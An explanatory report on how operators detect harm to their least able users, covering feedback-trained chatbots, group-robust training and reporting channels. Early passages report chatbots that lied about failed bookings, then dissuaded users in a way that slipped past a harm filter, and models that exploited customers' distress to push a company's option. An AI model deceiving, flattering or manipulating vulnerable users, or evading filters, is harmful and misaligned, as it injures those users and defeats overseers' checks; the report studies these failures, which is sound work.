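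One of the two kinds of fix that Williams and colleagues tried was to mix standard safety data into each round of training, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the benchmark scores, so a developer might have believed the problem had gone away.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions. Three gave the model a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and the fourth used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and instead tried to talk users out of booking, such as by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This got past the filter, and users would find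 it harder to recognise as an error.

We can't infer from these experiments how often real chatbots target vulnerable users, because the booking tool failed every time and the simulated users were sometimes implausible. Williams and colleagues aimed to show that the behaviour could emerge in plausible situations. Their 2% result makes this easier to accept, because only a small minority of users need to give this kind of feedback.

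### What later studies found

Bigger models don't reliably avoid the problem. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models on adapted versions of three of the tasks, with half the users gameable. Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy task, but more in tasks where a general-purpose chatbot gave advice or discussed politics. They seemed better both at following an explicit warning, such as being told that they were therapists, and at detecting a user who wanted validation.

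Earlier safety training protected some models in the therapy task. But Eshuijs and colleagues couldn't use the models' first replies or most safety benchmarks to predict which ones would turn out badly. Their largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for leading models.

People who aren't especially gullible can also approve of bad advice if they rate it before they know how it turns out. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 200 participants used a shopping chatbot to choose products whose features they couldn't see. They rated the chatbot after choosing and again after learning whether the product met their requirements. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback scored 3.74 out of 5 at first but 2.65 once people knew the outcome, and 64% regretted their decision.

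Liang and colleagues trained another chatbot on feedback that simulated users gave after seeing a simulated outcome. It scored 3.69 and then 3.71, with 23% regret. This looks like a promising fix when a developer can predict the result of following the advice, but it would be harder to apply to a conversation about whether to leave a job.

The theoretical analysis in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) suggests that modeling users' preferences more accurately wouldn't be enough to prevent sycophancy, because it comes from the preferences themselves. If people like agreement, even a perfect model of their preferences will reward it.

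A developer that replaced user feedback with AI judges would lose information that it may have no other way to get. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared answers that a model had revised with and without access to user feedback. The revisions made with feedback fixed significantly more of the users' problems, yet AI judges often preferred the answers that still had the problem.

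Models can also target vulnerable people without any training on feedback. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models a hidden instruction from a company, such as to persuade customers to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. They sent pairs of messages that differed in one sentence, so that, for example, only one customer was short of money. Twelve models used a customer's distress or money troubles to push the company's option. GPT-6.1-sol hardly followed such instructions.

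Some apparent weaknesses made exploitation less likely. The nine open models were slightly less likely to exploit customers who admitted that they didn't understand the subject than customers who claimed to know it, so a developer can't assume which users a model will treat worst. Paired messages are a good way to check because they measure the difference between two kinds of customer directly, while an average across customers would understate it.

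### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update shows that a large developer can also trust user approval too much. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, better use of memory, and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because the user trial was favourable. It has since promised that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release even when such trials look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and said it planned to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, which is close to what Liang and colleagues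 recommend.

OpenAI described the update as a general change in the model's personality and gave no evidence that it had singled out vulnerable users the way the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment did. The flattery was so widespread that many able users saw it, which probably helps explain why OpenAI withdrew the update so quickly. A model that flattered only 2% of users might have stayed in use much longer. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so 2% would have been 10 million people. Some of them would surely have complained, but OpenAI would have had to find their complaints among a much larger number of thumbs up.

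### Testing whether one group reports too often

An operator can look for such patterns by recording who sends each report. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that checks, after every new report, whether any group is over-represented, meaning that its share of reports is more than β times its share of the system's users. The operator chooses β and must know each group's share of users.

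Checking this many times for many groups would normally produce false alarms. One version of the test avoids them by imagining a gambler for each group, who starts with $1 and bets that the next report will come from that group. After each report, the test updates the group's score, which is the logarithm of the gambler's money:

new score = old score + ln(1 + λ(x − βμ))

Here μ is the group's share of users, x is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, which the algorithm adjusts using earlier reports. The test flags the group when the score reaches ln(number of groups ÷ α), where α is the highest acceptable chance of ever flagging any group wrongly.

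Suppose a group makes up 10% of users, β is 1.5 and λ stays at 1. A report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.85, and any other report multiplies it by 0.85. If the group sends exactly 15% of reports, the gambler breaks even on average, so a large fortune is strong evidence that the true share is higher. With 29 groups and an α of 10%, the test flags the group once the gambler has $290. If 16 of the first 40 reports came from the group, the gambler would have about $380, so the test would have flagged the group.

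Dai and colleagues tried this on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set β at 2. The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, received by 23 March 2021, and males aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were at the highest risk, so the test could have given an earlier warning. But Dai and colleagues already knew which side effect to look for. The database also includes reports that doctors and manufacturers must make by law, so it doesn't depend only on patients who notice a problem and complain.

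Dai and colleagues' second example used 2019 data on American mortgages. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and they defined 115 groups by race, sex and age. Nobody had collected complaints, so they simulated three patterns of reporting. The table shows the average number of reports the test needed before it flagged its first group, and how often that group suffered the harm compared with the average applicant.

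| Who reports most | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | Harm in flagged group | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | Harm in flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 times average | 16,425 | 1.98 times average |
| All refused applicants equally | 519 | 1.65 times average | 9,977 | 1.89 times average |
| Refused applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 times average | 4,629 | 1.76 times average |

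The flagged groups really had suffered more harm, even when many of the reports came from people whom the lender had good reason to refuse. With a higher β, the test flagged worse-affected groups but needed many more reports. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and raising it.

Like a raw complaint count, over-representation mixes harm with readiness to report it:

over-representation = relative harm × relative reporting

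Both terms on the right compare the group with the population average. To draw conclusions about harm, the operator has to assume a limit on relative reporting. If no group sends more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per harm, a group over-represented by a factor of 1.75 must suffer at least 1.4 times the average harm (1.75 ÷ 1.25).

This limit guards against groups that complain a lot, but it doesn't help the test detect harm to groups that rarely complain. Suppose a system harms a group three times as often as average, and the group sends a quarter as many reports per harm. Its over-representation is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, so it looks under-represented, and the test is very unlikely to flag it however many reports arrive. The mortgage simulation didn't cover this case, because the chance of reporting depended on applicants' finances and never directly on their race, sex or age.

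Small groups are at a further disadvantage, since the test will usually flag the larger of two equally over-represented groups first. An operator can test only the groups it can identify, and it may know its users' ages but not which of them struggle to read.

### What reaches an incident database

Regulators and researchers often can't see an operator's own reports, so they rely on public databases of AI incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an incident must pass to enter such a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause and record it. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the incident must fit the database's definition.

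Small differences at each filter compound, as they do in the correction rate. If 80% of one kind of incident passes each filter, 26% will enter the database. If 50% of another kind passes each filter, fewer than 2% will.

A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user has a good chance of reaching the developer, especially if it spreads on social media. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language. No single borrower can afford to pursue the problem, and no journalist covers it. The lender eventually replaces the model, and nobody identifies the pattern.

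AI incident databases depend heavily on news coverage and on the people who submit it. The AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors, most of whom sent in articles they happened to come across. A harm that no newspaper covers is therefore unlikely to appear in them, even if it affects many people.

Even when harms are reported, a rising count can mean that a system is becoming more dangerous, that more people are using it or that journalists are more interested. Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these explanations for American users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, but that rise alone doesn't show that chatbots became six times as dangerous.

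The researchers then estimated that exposure, the number of conversations in which such harm could occur, rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it also rose, from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but the rate fell from 60% to 33%.

These figures are rough because they apply OpenAI's data on ChatGPT to all chatbots. The totals may also be too high, because OpenAI measured the rate of bad replies in especially challenging conversations. Mengesha and colleagues estimate only a 59% probability that harm per conversation fell while exposure grew.

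They also treat all conversations alike, whatever the user's age. Most of the best-known suicides linked to chatbots involved teenagers, who often use companion apps designed to agree with them. The overall rate could have fallen while the rate for teenagers rose, and Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing teenagers separately.

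## What does machine learning show about optimizing for the worst-off group?

Developers can also overlook a badly served group when they train a model, because ordinary training aims for good average results. Researchers have tried training models to do well on their worst group, and have measured how much this helps that group and how much it worsens results for everyone else. Most of their experiments concern image classifiers and chatbots, not appeals, but they measure a trade-off that the operator of a channel also faces.

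### From average loss to worst loss

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so as to reduce its loss, which is a measure of how wrong the predictions are. In the notation of Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, ordinary training looks for the parameters that

minimize Σ p_g L_g

Here g stands for a group, p_g is the group's share of the training data, L_g is the model's average loss on that group, and Σ means adding up over all groups. A group that supplies 2% of the data therefore has 2% of the influence. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead looks for the parameters that

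minimize max_g L_g

where max_g picks out the largest of the group losses. The shares p_g have disappeared, so a small group counts as much as a large one if its loss is the highest.

Suppose one model has a loss of 0.1 on a group that supplies 90% of the data and 1.0 on a group that supplies the other 10%. A second model has losses of 0.2 and 0.4 on the same groups. Ordinary training minimizes average loss, so it selects the first model (0.19 against 0.22), while group DRO minimizes the worst group's loss and selects the second (0.4 against 1.0). Average-case and maximin evaluation can rank channels differently for the same reason, though they compare correction rates, where higher is better.

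The worst group can change from one moment to the next during training, so the algorithm shifts its attention gradually. It gives each group a weight q_g and repeats three steps, which Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, set out as follows:

1. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η L_g), where η controls the size of the step. Groups with a high loss gain the most.
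2. Divide every weight by the total, so that the weights again add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model's parameters a little to reduce the reweighted loss, Σ q_g L_g.

If two groups start with weights of 0.5, their losses are 0.2 and 1.0, and η is 1, the first step gives 0.61 and 1.36. Dividing by the total gives new weights of 0.31 and 0.69. If the losses didn't change, the second group's weight would reach 0.83 after another round. But the model is now learning mostly from the second group, so that group's loss should fall, and its weight stops growing once its loss is no longer the higher of the two.

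### Why large networks needed restraint

Researchers had proposed group DRO before 2019, but mostly for models too limited to fit their training data perfectly. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applied it to large neural networks, and later work usually starts from this version. The paper used three datasets, each with a misleading shortcut.

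Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. The model has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, but most waterbirds appear on water, so it can do well by using the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the model has to classify hair as blond or dark, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, it has to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never", so the model can easily misclassify a sentence that contains such a word but doesn't contradict the other sentence.

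The table shows accuracy on new examples.

| Dataset and training | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5% | 65.7% | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
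| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8% | 66.0% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but did almost nothing on the other two datasets. The networks were large enough to get nearly every training example right, including those in the smallest groups. Once every group's training loss is close to zero, no group has a high loss for the algorithm to prioritize. Failures appear only on new examples, because a network can memorize 56 photographs of waterbirds on land without learning to recognize the bird.

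Regularization, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely, changed this. Sagawa and colleagues tried a penalty on large parameters, which they made 10,000 times as strong as usual for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. They also tried early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data. The model could no longer get every training example right, so the objective determined which ones it got wrong. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ordinary training got 35.7% of the worst group's training images right, while group DRO got 97.5%. The penalty didn't help on MultiNLI, but early stopping did.

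Regularization without group DRO cut accuracy for the worst group on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3% in one case and 6.7% in another. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.5 points, so a developer who watched only the average might have missed the drop for the worst group.

Even with a strong penalty, the smallest Waterbirds group did 15.4 points worse on new images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the developer chooses. With C at 2, this adds about 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.04 for a group of 3,000. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With C at 4, the small groups began to do better at the expense of the large ones.

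### What did it cost everyone else?

Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with upweighting, which samples every group equally often, regardless of how well the model does on it. They tuned all three methods over a wider range of settings. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
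| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Upweighting got most of the benefit on the two image datasets. On MultiNLI it did worse than ordinary training on both measures, apparently because it put too much emphasis on a rare group. Upweighting weights groups only by size, and a small group isn't always a difficult one.

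Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 percentage points and reduced average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points, but the worst group can be very small. Suppose blond men are the worst group in CelebA under ordinary training and make up 0.85% of the test images, as they do of the training images. For every 1,000 images, group DRO then gets at least 3.5 more blond men right. But it gets 20 fewer images right overall, so it must make at least 23.5 extra mistakes on everybody else. Those mistakes are spread over about 991 images, and most people in the larger groups would hardly notice them. Still, somebody who wants as few errors as possible would prefer ordinary training.

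### Simpler methods and newer results

Developers may not need group DRO to help the worst group. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that balancing the data matched the best methods, let models train faster and added no settings to tune. They balanced classes (such as blond and dark hair) as well as groups, and tried discarding examples as well as reweighting them. This may be why they had more success than Sagawa and colleagues had with upweighting.

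They also found that group labels matter more when a developer chooses between finished models than during training. This suggests that an operator could benefit from scoring several candidate channels by how well each works for the group it serves worst, even if nobody designed any of them with that group in mind.

An approach that needs even less computation retrains only the network's last layer. It takes its name from the 2022 paper *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. As Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) explain in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, the argument is that ordinary training already teaches a network to recognize the bird as well as the background, but the last layer, which turns these features into a prediction, relies too heavily on the background. Developers can therefore retrain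 that layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. When Le and colleagues tested the method on medical and other data, they found that it could raise worst-group accuracy but that the model remained susceptible to shortcuts.

Recent comparisons still favour some kind of correction over ordinary training. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) compared five methods of training only a model's last layer on Waterbirds and CelebA. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% with ordinary training, while the other methods' averages ranged from 63% to 95%. These figures exclude 33 of 200 runs because their worst-group accuracy fell below a minimum set for the method, so they probably overstate the methods' performance somewhat.

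Most of these methods need somebody to identify the groups. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts the methods by how many group labels they need. Group DRO needs a label for every training example, last-layer retraining needs labels only for a smaller validation set, and some newer methods need none. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), group DRO's results fluctuated, most likely because the validation data contained only two examples from each minority group. On an artificial dataset of squares, group DRO raised the average of the groups' accuracies from 51.1% to 61.3%, and last-layer retraining raised it to only 52.1%. A method called CFKD, which doesn't use group labels, reached 94.5%.

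The newest work also questions whether the group with the highest loss is the right one to help. Konti, Tschand and colleagues studied hospital patients who had undergone different combinations of tests. If one group's tests reveal little about its illness, no model can predict the outcome well for that group, but group DRO will keep giving it more weight. They therefore use excess loss, the difference between a group's loss and the lowest loss achievable for it:

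excess loss = L_g − L*_g

Suppose one group has a loss of 0.9 that could fall to 0.85 at best, while another has a loss of 0.6 that could fall to 0.2. Group DRO concentrates on the first group, where almost no improvement is possible. Using excess loss shifts the focus to the second, where loss could fall by 0.4. Nobody knows the lowest loss each group could reach, L*_g, so Konti, Tschand and colleagues estimate it by training several kinds of model on each group separately and testing the best one on held-out patients. Their full method, which also transfers learning between groups, reduced worst-group loss by up to 79% compared with other methods.

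A similar distinction would help an operator whose least able users rarely get corrections. Some of these users may be disputing errors that are very hard to prove, such as a wrong income figure from a job that paid cash. Others may just need a form in their own language. A pilot that gave a few people from each group as much help as possible would show roughly how much each group's correction rate could rise.

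### When badly served users leave

Developers often retrain a model on data from the people who still use it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, showed how this can turn a small difference between groups into a large one. Suppose a speech recognizer works badly for people with a minority accent. Some of them stop using it, so the next version learns from fewer of their recordings and serves them worse, and more of them leave. Their model of this process is:

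users next round = users now × retention rate + new users

The retention rate falls as the group's loss rises. Suppose 1,000 people join each of two groups every month, and the share of users who leave each month equals the group's error rate. A group with a 10% error rate settles at 10,000 users. A group with a 25% error rate settles at 4,000, so it supplies 29% of the data even though it gets half of all newcomers. If retraining on this data raises the second group's error rate to 40%, it shrinks to 2,500 users, or 20% of the data.

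The process can start even when a model serves two groups equally well. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated this with groups of the same size. Random fluctuations made one group slightly smaller, ordinary training then favoured the larger one, and after 500 rounds almost no data came from the smaller group.

Their remedy works without knowing who belongs to which group. The developer sets a threshold η (a different quantity from the step size above) and trains the model to

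minimize the average of max(loss − η, 0)²

Examples with a loss below η don't count, and squaring the excess over η gives extra weight to the worst. With η at 1, a loss of 1.2 contributes 0.04 and a loss of 2.0 contributes 1, or 25 times as much. If a group is doing badly, many of its members will have losses above η, so the model learns more from them. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that an objective of this kind puts an upper limit on every group's loss, given a minimum size for the smallest group. In the simulation, the objective kept accuracy for the smaller group at about 80%.

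Hashimoto and colleagues also tested their method on text autocompletion, using tweets in standard American English and in a minority dialect, African-American English. They trained ten autocomplete systems on different mixtures of the two, half with the ordinary objective and half with their own. A thousand online workers each copied out ten tweets in one dialect with help from one of the systems, then rated it and said whether they would keep using it. In a simulation over time based on these answers, the method raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%, while the figures for standard English fell only slightly.

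The workers didn't choose their dialect, and nobody actually left, so the experiment is better evidence of how people rate the systems than of what real users would do. Hashimoto and colleagues also warn against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the examples with the highest losses may not belong to the groups that society has treated unfairly. Some may be noise, and an attacker could create others. An operator that gave priority to the angriest or strangest complaints would run the same risk.

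A channel can have a similar feedback loop. If the operator fixes few of a group's problems, members report less, and the operator then fixes even fewer. But the operator can't rely on falling user numbers as a warning, because some users can't leave. A person who depends on a benefits system may stay in the user figures for years after giving up on its complaints form.

### Trading the average for the tail

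Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also trained models without group labels. One version of their method minimizes the average loss on a set share of the data, made up of the worst-off examples. Setting the share to 10% protects any group that makes up at least a tenth of the data, while setting it to 100% is the same as ordinary training. The developer can therefore adjust the share to compromise between average and worst-case performance.

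In one experiment, researchers trained models to recognize handwritten digits and mixed in a few typewritten ones. When 1% of the training images were typewritten, the robust method reduced the error rate on typewritten digits from 6.01% to 5.18%, and on typewritten nines, which were among the hardest, from 10.73% to 5.81%. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell by at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. But when the training data contained no typewritten digits, the robust method raised the error rate on typewritten sixes from 35.63% to 38.39%.

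Adding examples helped more than changing the objective. When typewritten digits made up 0.1% of the data, the robust method reduced the error rate on them from 12.14% to 10.4%. Raising their share to 1% while keeping ordinary training reduced it to 6.01%. An operator with very few reports from its least able users may likewise do better to look for more such reports than to give extra weight to the ones it has.

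Sometimes helping the worst-off group didn't hurt the others. In a test with 120 breeds of dog, a model could make five guesses about each photograph. On the hardest breed, the robust method included the right answer 17% of the time, compared with 3% for ordinary training. Overall accuracy also rose, from 28% to 38%. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that their method also worked as a kind of regularization here, so they don't treat the experiment as proof that robustness has no downside. According to their theory, strong protection can require much more data. To halve the error in an ordinary estimate, a developer typically needs 4 times as many examples. With a setting that protects against larger shifts in the data, it can take 16 times as many, because the result depends on rare events.

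### Whose preferences does a chatbot learn?

Chatbot developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to score well with the reward model. If two groups want different things, a single reward model has to average their preferences. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such a reward model predicted each group's choices as one group became larger than the other. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, weights each group by its share of users.

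| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

At a ratio of 10:1, the reward model predicted the minority's choices worse than chance, but its weighted average accuracy was slightly higher than when the groups were equal. A developer who looked only at this average would have missed the problem.

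Chakraborty and colleagues' solution, MaxMin-RLHF, first sorts users into groups by their choices. It starts with several reward models, assigns each user to the one that best predicts that user's choices, retrains the models and repeats. In their tests, every user was in the right group after four rounds. Each step of the chatbot's training then aims to raise its score with whichever group currently scores it lowest.

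The MaxMin-RLHF paper tested this on three pairs of groups with different preferences, measuring how often each group would prefer the new chatbot's answers to the original's. With a single reward model and a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority data, the minority preferred the new chatbot 45 to 46% of the time. With MaxMin-RLHF, that rose to 56 to 60%, and the majority's rate rose slightly too. Just balancing the two groups in the data gave the minority about half to four-fifths of that gain. But the test used only 50 questions, and GPT-4 both played the users and judged the answers, so differences of one or two points mean little.

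In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) applied the reweighting steps of group DRO to a method that needs no separate reward model. They trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, and gave it the country of each answer. The method gave more weight to the two countries whose opinions the model predicted worst. This improved results for the worst-performing country and narrowed the gap between countries. They found no significant advantage when groups were the same size and equally easy to learn. They also acknowledge that pure worst-case training may be too cautious, so they offer a setting that mixes it with average-case training.

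Protecting the worst group can also make training harder. *MPO* (2025) points out that MaxMin-RLHF has to train several reward models and that balancing competing goals makes training unstable. Group DRO, by contrast, added less than 5% to training time in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. Developers now use it for purposes other than fairness between people. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, groups problems by difficulty so that a model doesn't spend most of its training on easy ones.

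### Does the analogy hold for channels?

These experiments give an operator good reason to distrust averages. Models with average accuracies around 95% were wrong on more than half of one group, and preference training could work against a minority without lowering the overall score. Helping the worst-off group usually lowered the average by a few percentage points and occasionally raised it, which suggests that it need not do great harm to everyone else.

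The analogy is weakest on what the operator can see, because a channel has no complete list of errors. Every image in CelebA has a correct label, so group DRO can calculate the loss for blond men without relying on complaints. In the worked example at the start, among users who filed, reviewers corrected the error for 80% of the able and 50% of the least able. Optimizing on these cases alone would target this moderate gap in reviews and miss the much larger gap in detection and filing, where 98% of the least able users drop out.

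Methods that don't need group labels have the same weakness. Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy, like Raval's weights for fraud complaints, can't help people who never file, because they supply no example to reweight. The few reports from the least able users may also be unrepresentative, since those who manage to file are probably the most able of them. Konti, Shen and colleagues address a related problem by assuming that each group's training data may differ somewhat from the group itself, and preparing for the worst case within that range. Their method could allow for some distortion, but it still needs data about the group, so an operator would first have to find the errors that went unreported.

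Channels also differ from models in how they share resources. A neural network can sometimes get better at recognizing one breed of dog without getting worse at another, but a reviewer who spends an hour on one appeal can't spend that hour on another. Suppose reviewers have 100 hours. Able users file 90 appeals that take an hour each, and the least able file 10 that take three hours each because somebody has to track down missing documents. To complete as many reviews as possible, the operator should take all 90 of the able users' appeals and 3 of the others, for a total of 93. If it wants to review at least 60% of each group's appeals, it can take 82 and 6, for a total of 88. If it follows maximin and makes the lower of the two groups' review rates as high as possible, it should take 73 and 9, for a total of 82.

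*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proves a similar point about developers who can collect only limited feedback. Maximizing the average can leave some groups' minimum needs unmet even when the budget would cover everyone's. In the example, the operator had enough hours to give both groups 60%, but maximizing the total gave the least able group 30%. The paper also shows that weighting the groups suitably can produce an allocation that meets the minimums.

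The loss in the example, 5 or 11 fewer reviews out of 93, is also moderate, but only because the difficult appeals take three hours each. If they took ten, reviewing 6 of them would leave time for only 40 of the able users' appeals. An operator therefore can't use the few percentage points lost with group DRO on CelebA to estimate how much its own users would lose under maximin.

An operator also can't infer from group DRO's success that it should judge its channel by the worst group. Developers choose a training objective because of the model it produces, and they can judge that model by a different standard. Duchi and Namkoong's robust objective improved average performance on dog breeds, while Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used simple balancing to improve the worst group. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats the choice between average and worst-case results as a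 question about values when people's preferences differ. Hashimoto and colleagues, who were inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, likewise leave it to others to debate whether he was right.

Also, an objective only ranks the available options. A channel that corrects 2% of the errors that harm its least able users scores better under maximin than one that corrects 1%, but the operator still has to decide whether 2% is good enough to launch the channel.

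## How can a channel's results for its least able users be measured?

An operator has to decide which groups of users to compare, then collect new data on how often the errors affecting each group are corrected. It can't find its least able users in its complaint records, because those records leave out everyone who stayed silent.

### Which groups should an operator compare?

Many evaluations compare demographic groups, such as people of different races, genders or ages. A good reason for this, given in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021), is that poor performance for an already disadvantaged group may compound existing injustices. But the paper also explains that it is hard to assign people to these groups, because official records may not match how somebody identifies, and guessing from appearance can be inaccurate and stigmatizing.

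Demographic groups can also be too broad to reveal the least able users. Suppose errors harm 200 people over 65, and the channel corrects the errors for 24% of them, the same share as for younger people. If 160 of the 200 are comfortable online and 29% of them get corrections, only 4% of the other 40 do. Barocas and colleagues recommend looking at combinations of characteristics as well as single ones, but each extra characteristic leaves fewer people in each group.

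A short test of reading, language or digital skill measures the obstacle more directly. If people with low reading scores rarely get corrections, the operator has a fairly good idea of what to fix. But people may manage much less with a sick child at home and a deadline on Friday than they do when tested in a quiet room. People who read badly may also avoid a study that begins with a reading test.

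The operator can also group people by circumstance, such as whether they depend on benefits, share a phone or have recently arrived in the country. For *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) sent simulated phishing emails to a company's employees and found that the most vulnerable were those who used computers every day, but only for repetitive tasks in specialized software. These employees did worse than colleagues who didn't need a computer for their work, so asking only how much people use computers would not have identified them. When the German consumer federation vzbv reviewed ten online platforms, it checked their reporting channels with and without a user account, and on the five social networks it also used the account of a minor.

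Circumstances change, however, and people may not want to disclose them. There are also so many possible circumstances that an operator could end up with hundreds of tiny groups. The operator would probably do best to use ability and circumstance to find the least able users, and demographic categories to check whether those users come mostly from groups that already face discrimination.

When the operator does the evaluation, it needs to know who belongs to each group it has chosen. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied*, Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025) studied the records of 5.3 million American patients whose race was eventually recorded, though for 73% of them this information arrived late. They reconstructed what an evaluator would have seen immediately after the first quarter of 2018, when race was available for only 59% of the patients in that analysis. In Arkansas, Hispanic patients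 and Asian or Pacific Islander patients seemed to have almost the same rate of high blood pressure. Once the missing race data arrived, the gap for that quarter was more than 5 percentage points.

The early figures were wrong because patients with late records were older and less healthy than the rest and visited the doctor more often. For individual medical practices, 13.39% of the estimates were off by more than 10 points. Inferring race from patients' names and addresses didn't solve the problem. An operator that learns about users' disabilities or language needs only after several contacts could make a similar mistake, since the people it knows least about may be those who gave up after the first.

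### How a seeded-error test works

In a seeded-error test, researchers give people outputs or decisions with known errors and record what happens. They therefore start with a complete list of victims, which Raval could get only for companies that had been caught, and they don't need several people to report the same problem, as the duplicate-report method does. A test could work as follows:

1. The researchers collect mistakes that the system has really made, and experts agree on the correct answers. They leave out any that could hurt a participant, such as a wrong dose of medicine.
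2. They recruit people from each group and decide at random who gets an error and who gets a correct result.
3. They give everyone a realistic task and the evidence they would normally have. Someone who is supposed to spot a wrong income figure needs a payslip to compare it with.
4. Participants can use the operator's real channel, but nobody tells them to report anything.
5. The researchers follow each report until the operator responds. The reviewers don't know which reports belong to the test.
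6. Afterwards, the researchers ask participants whether they noticed anything wrong. Asking earlier would give the error away.

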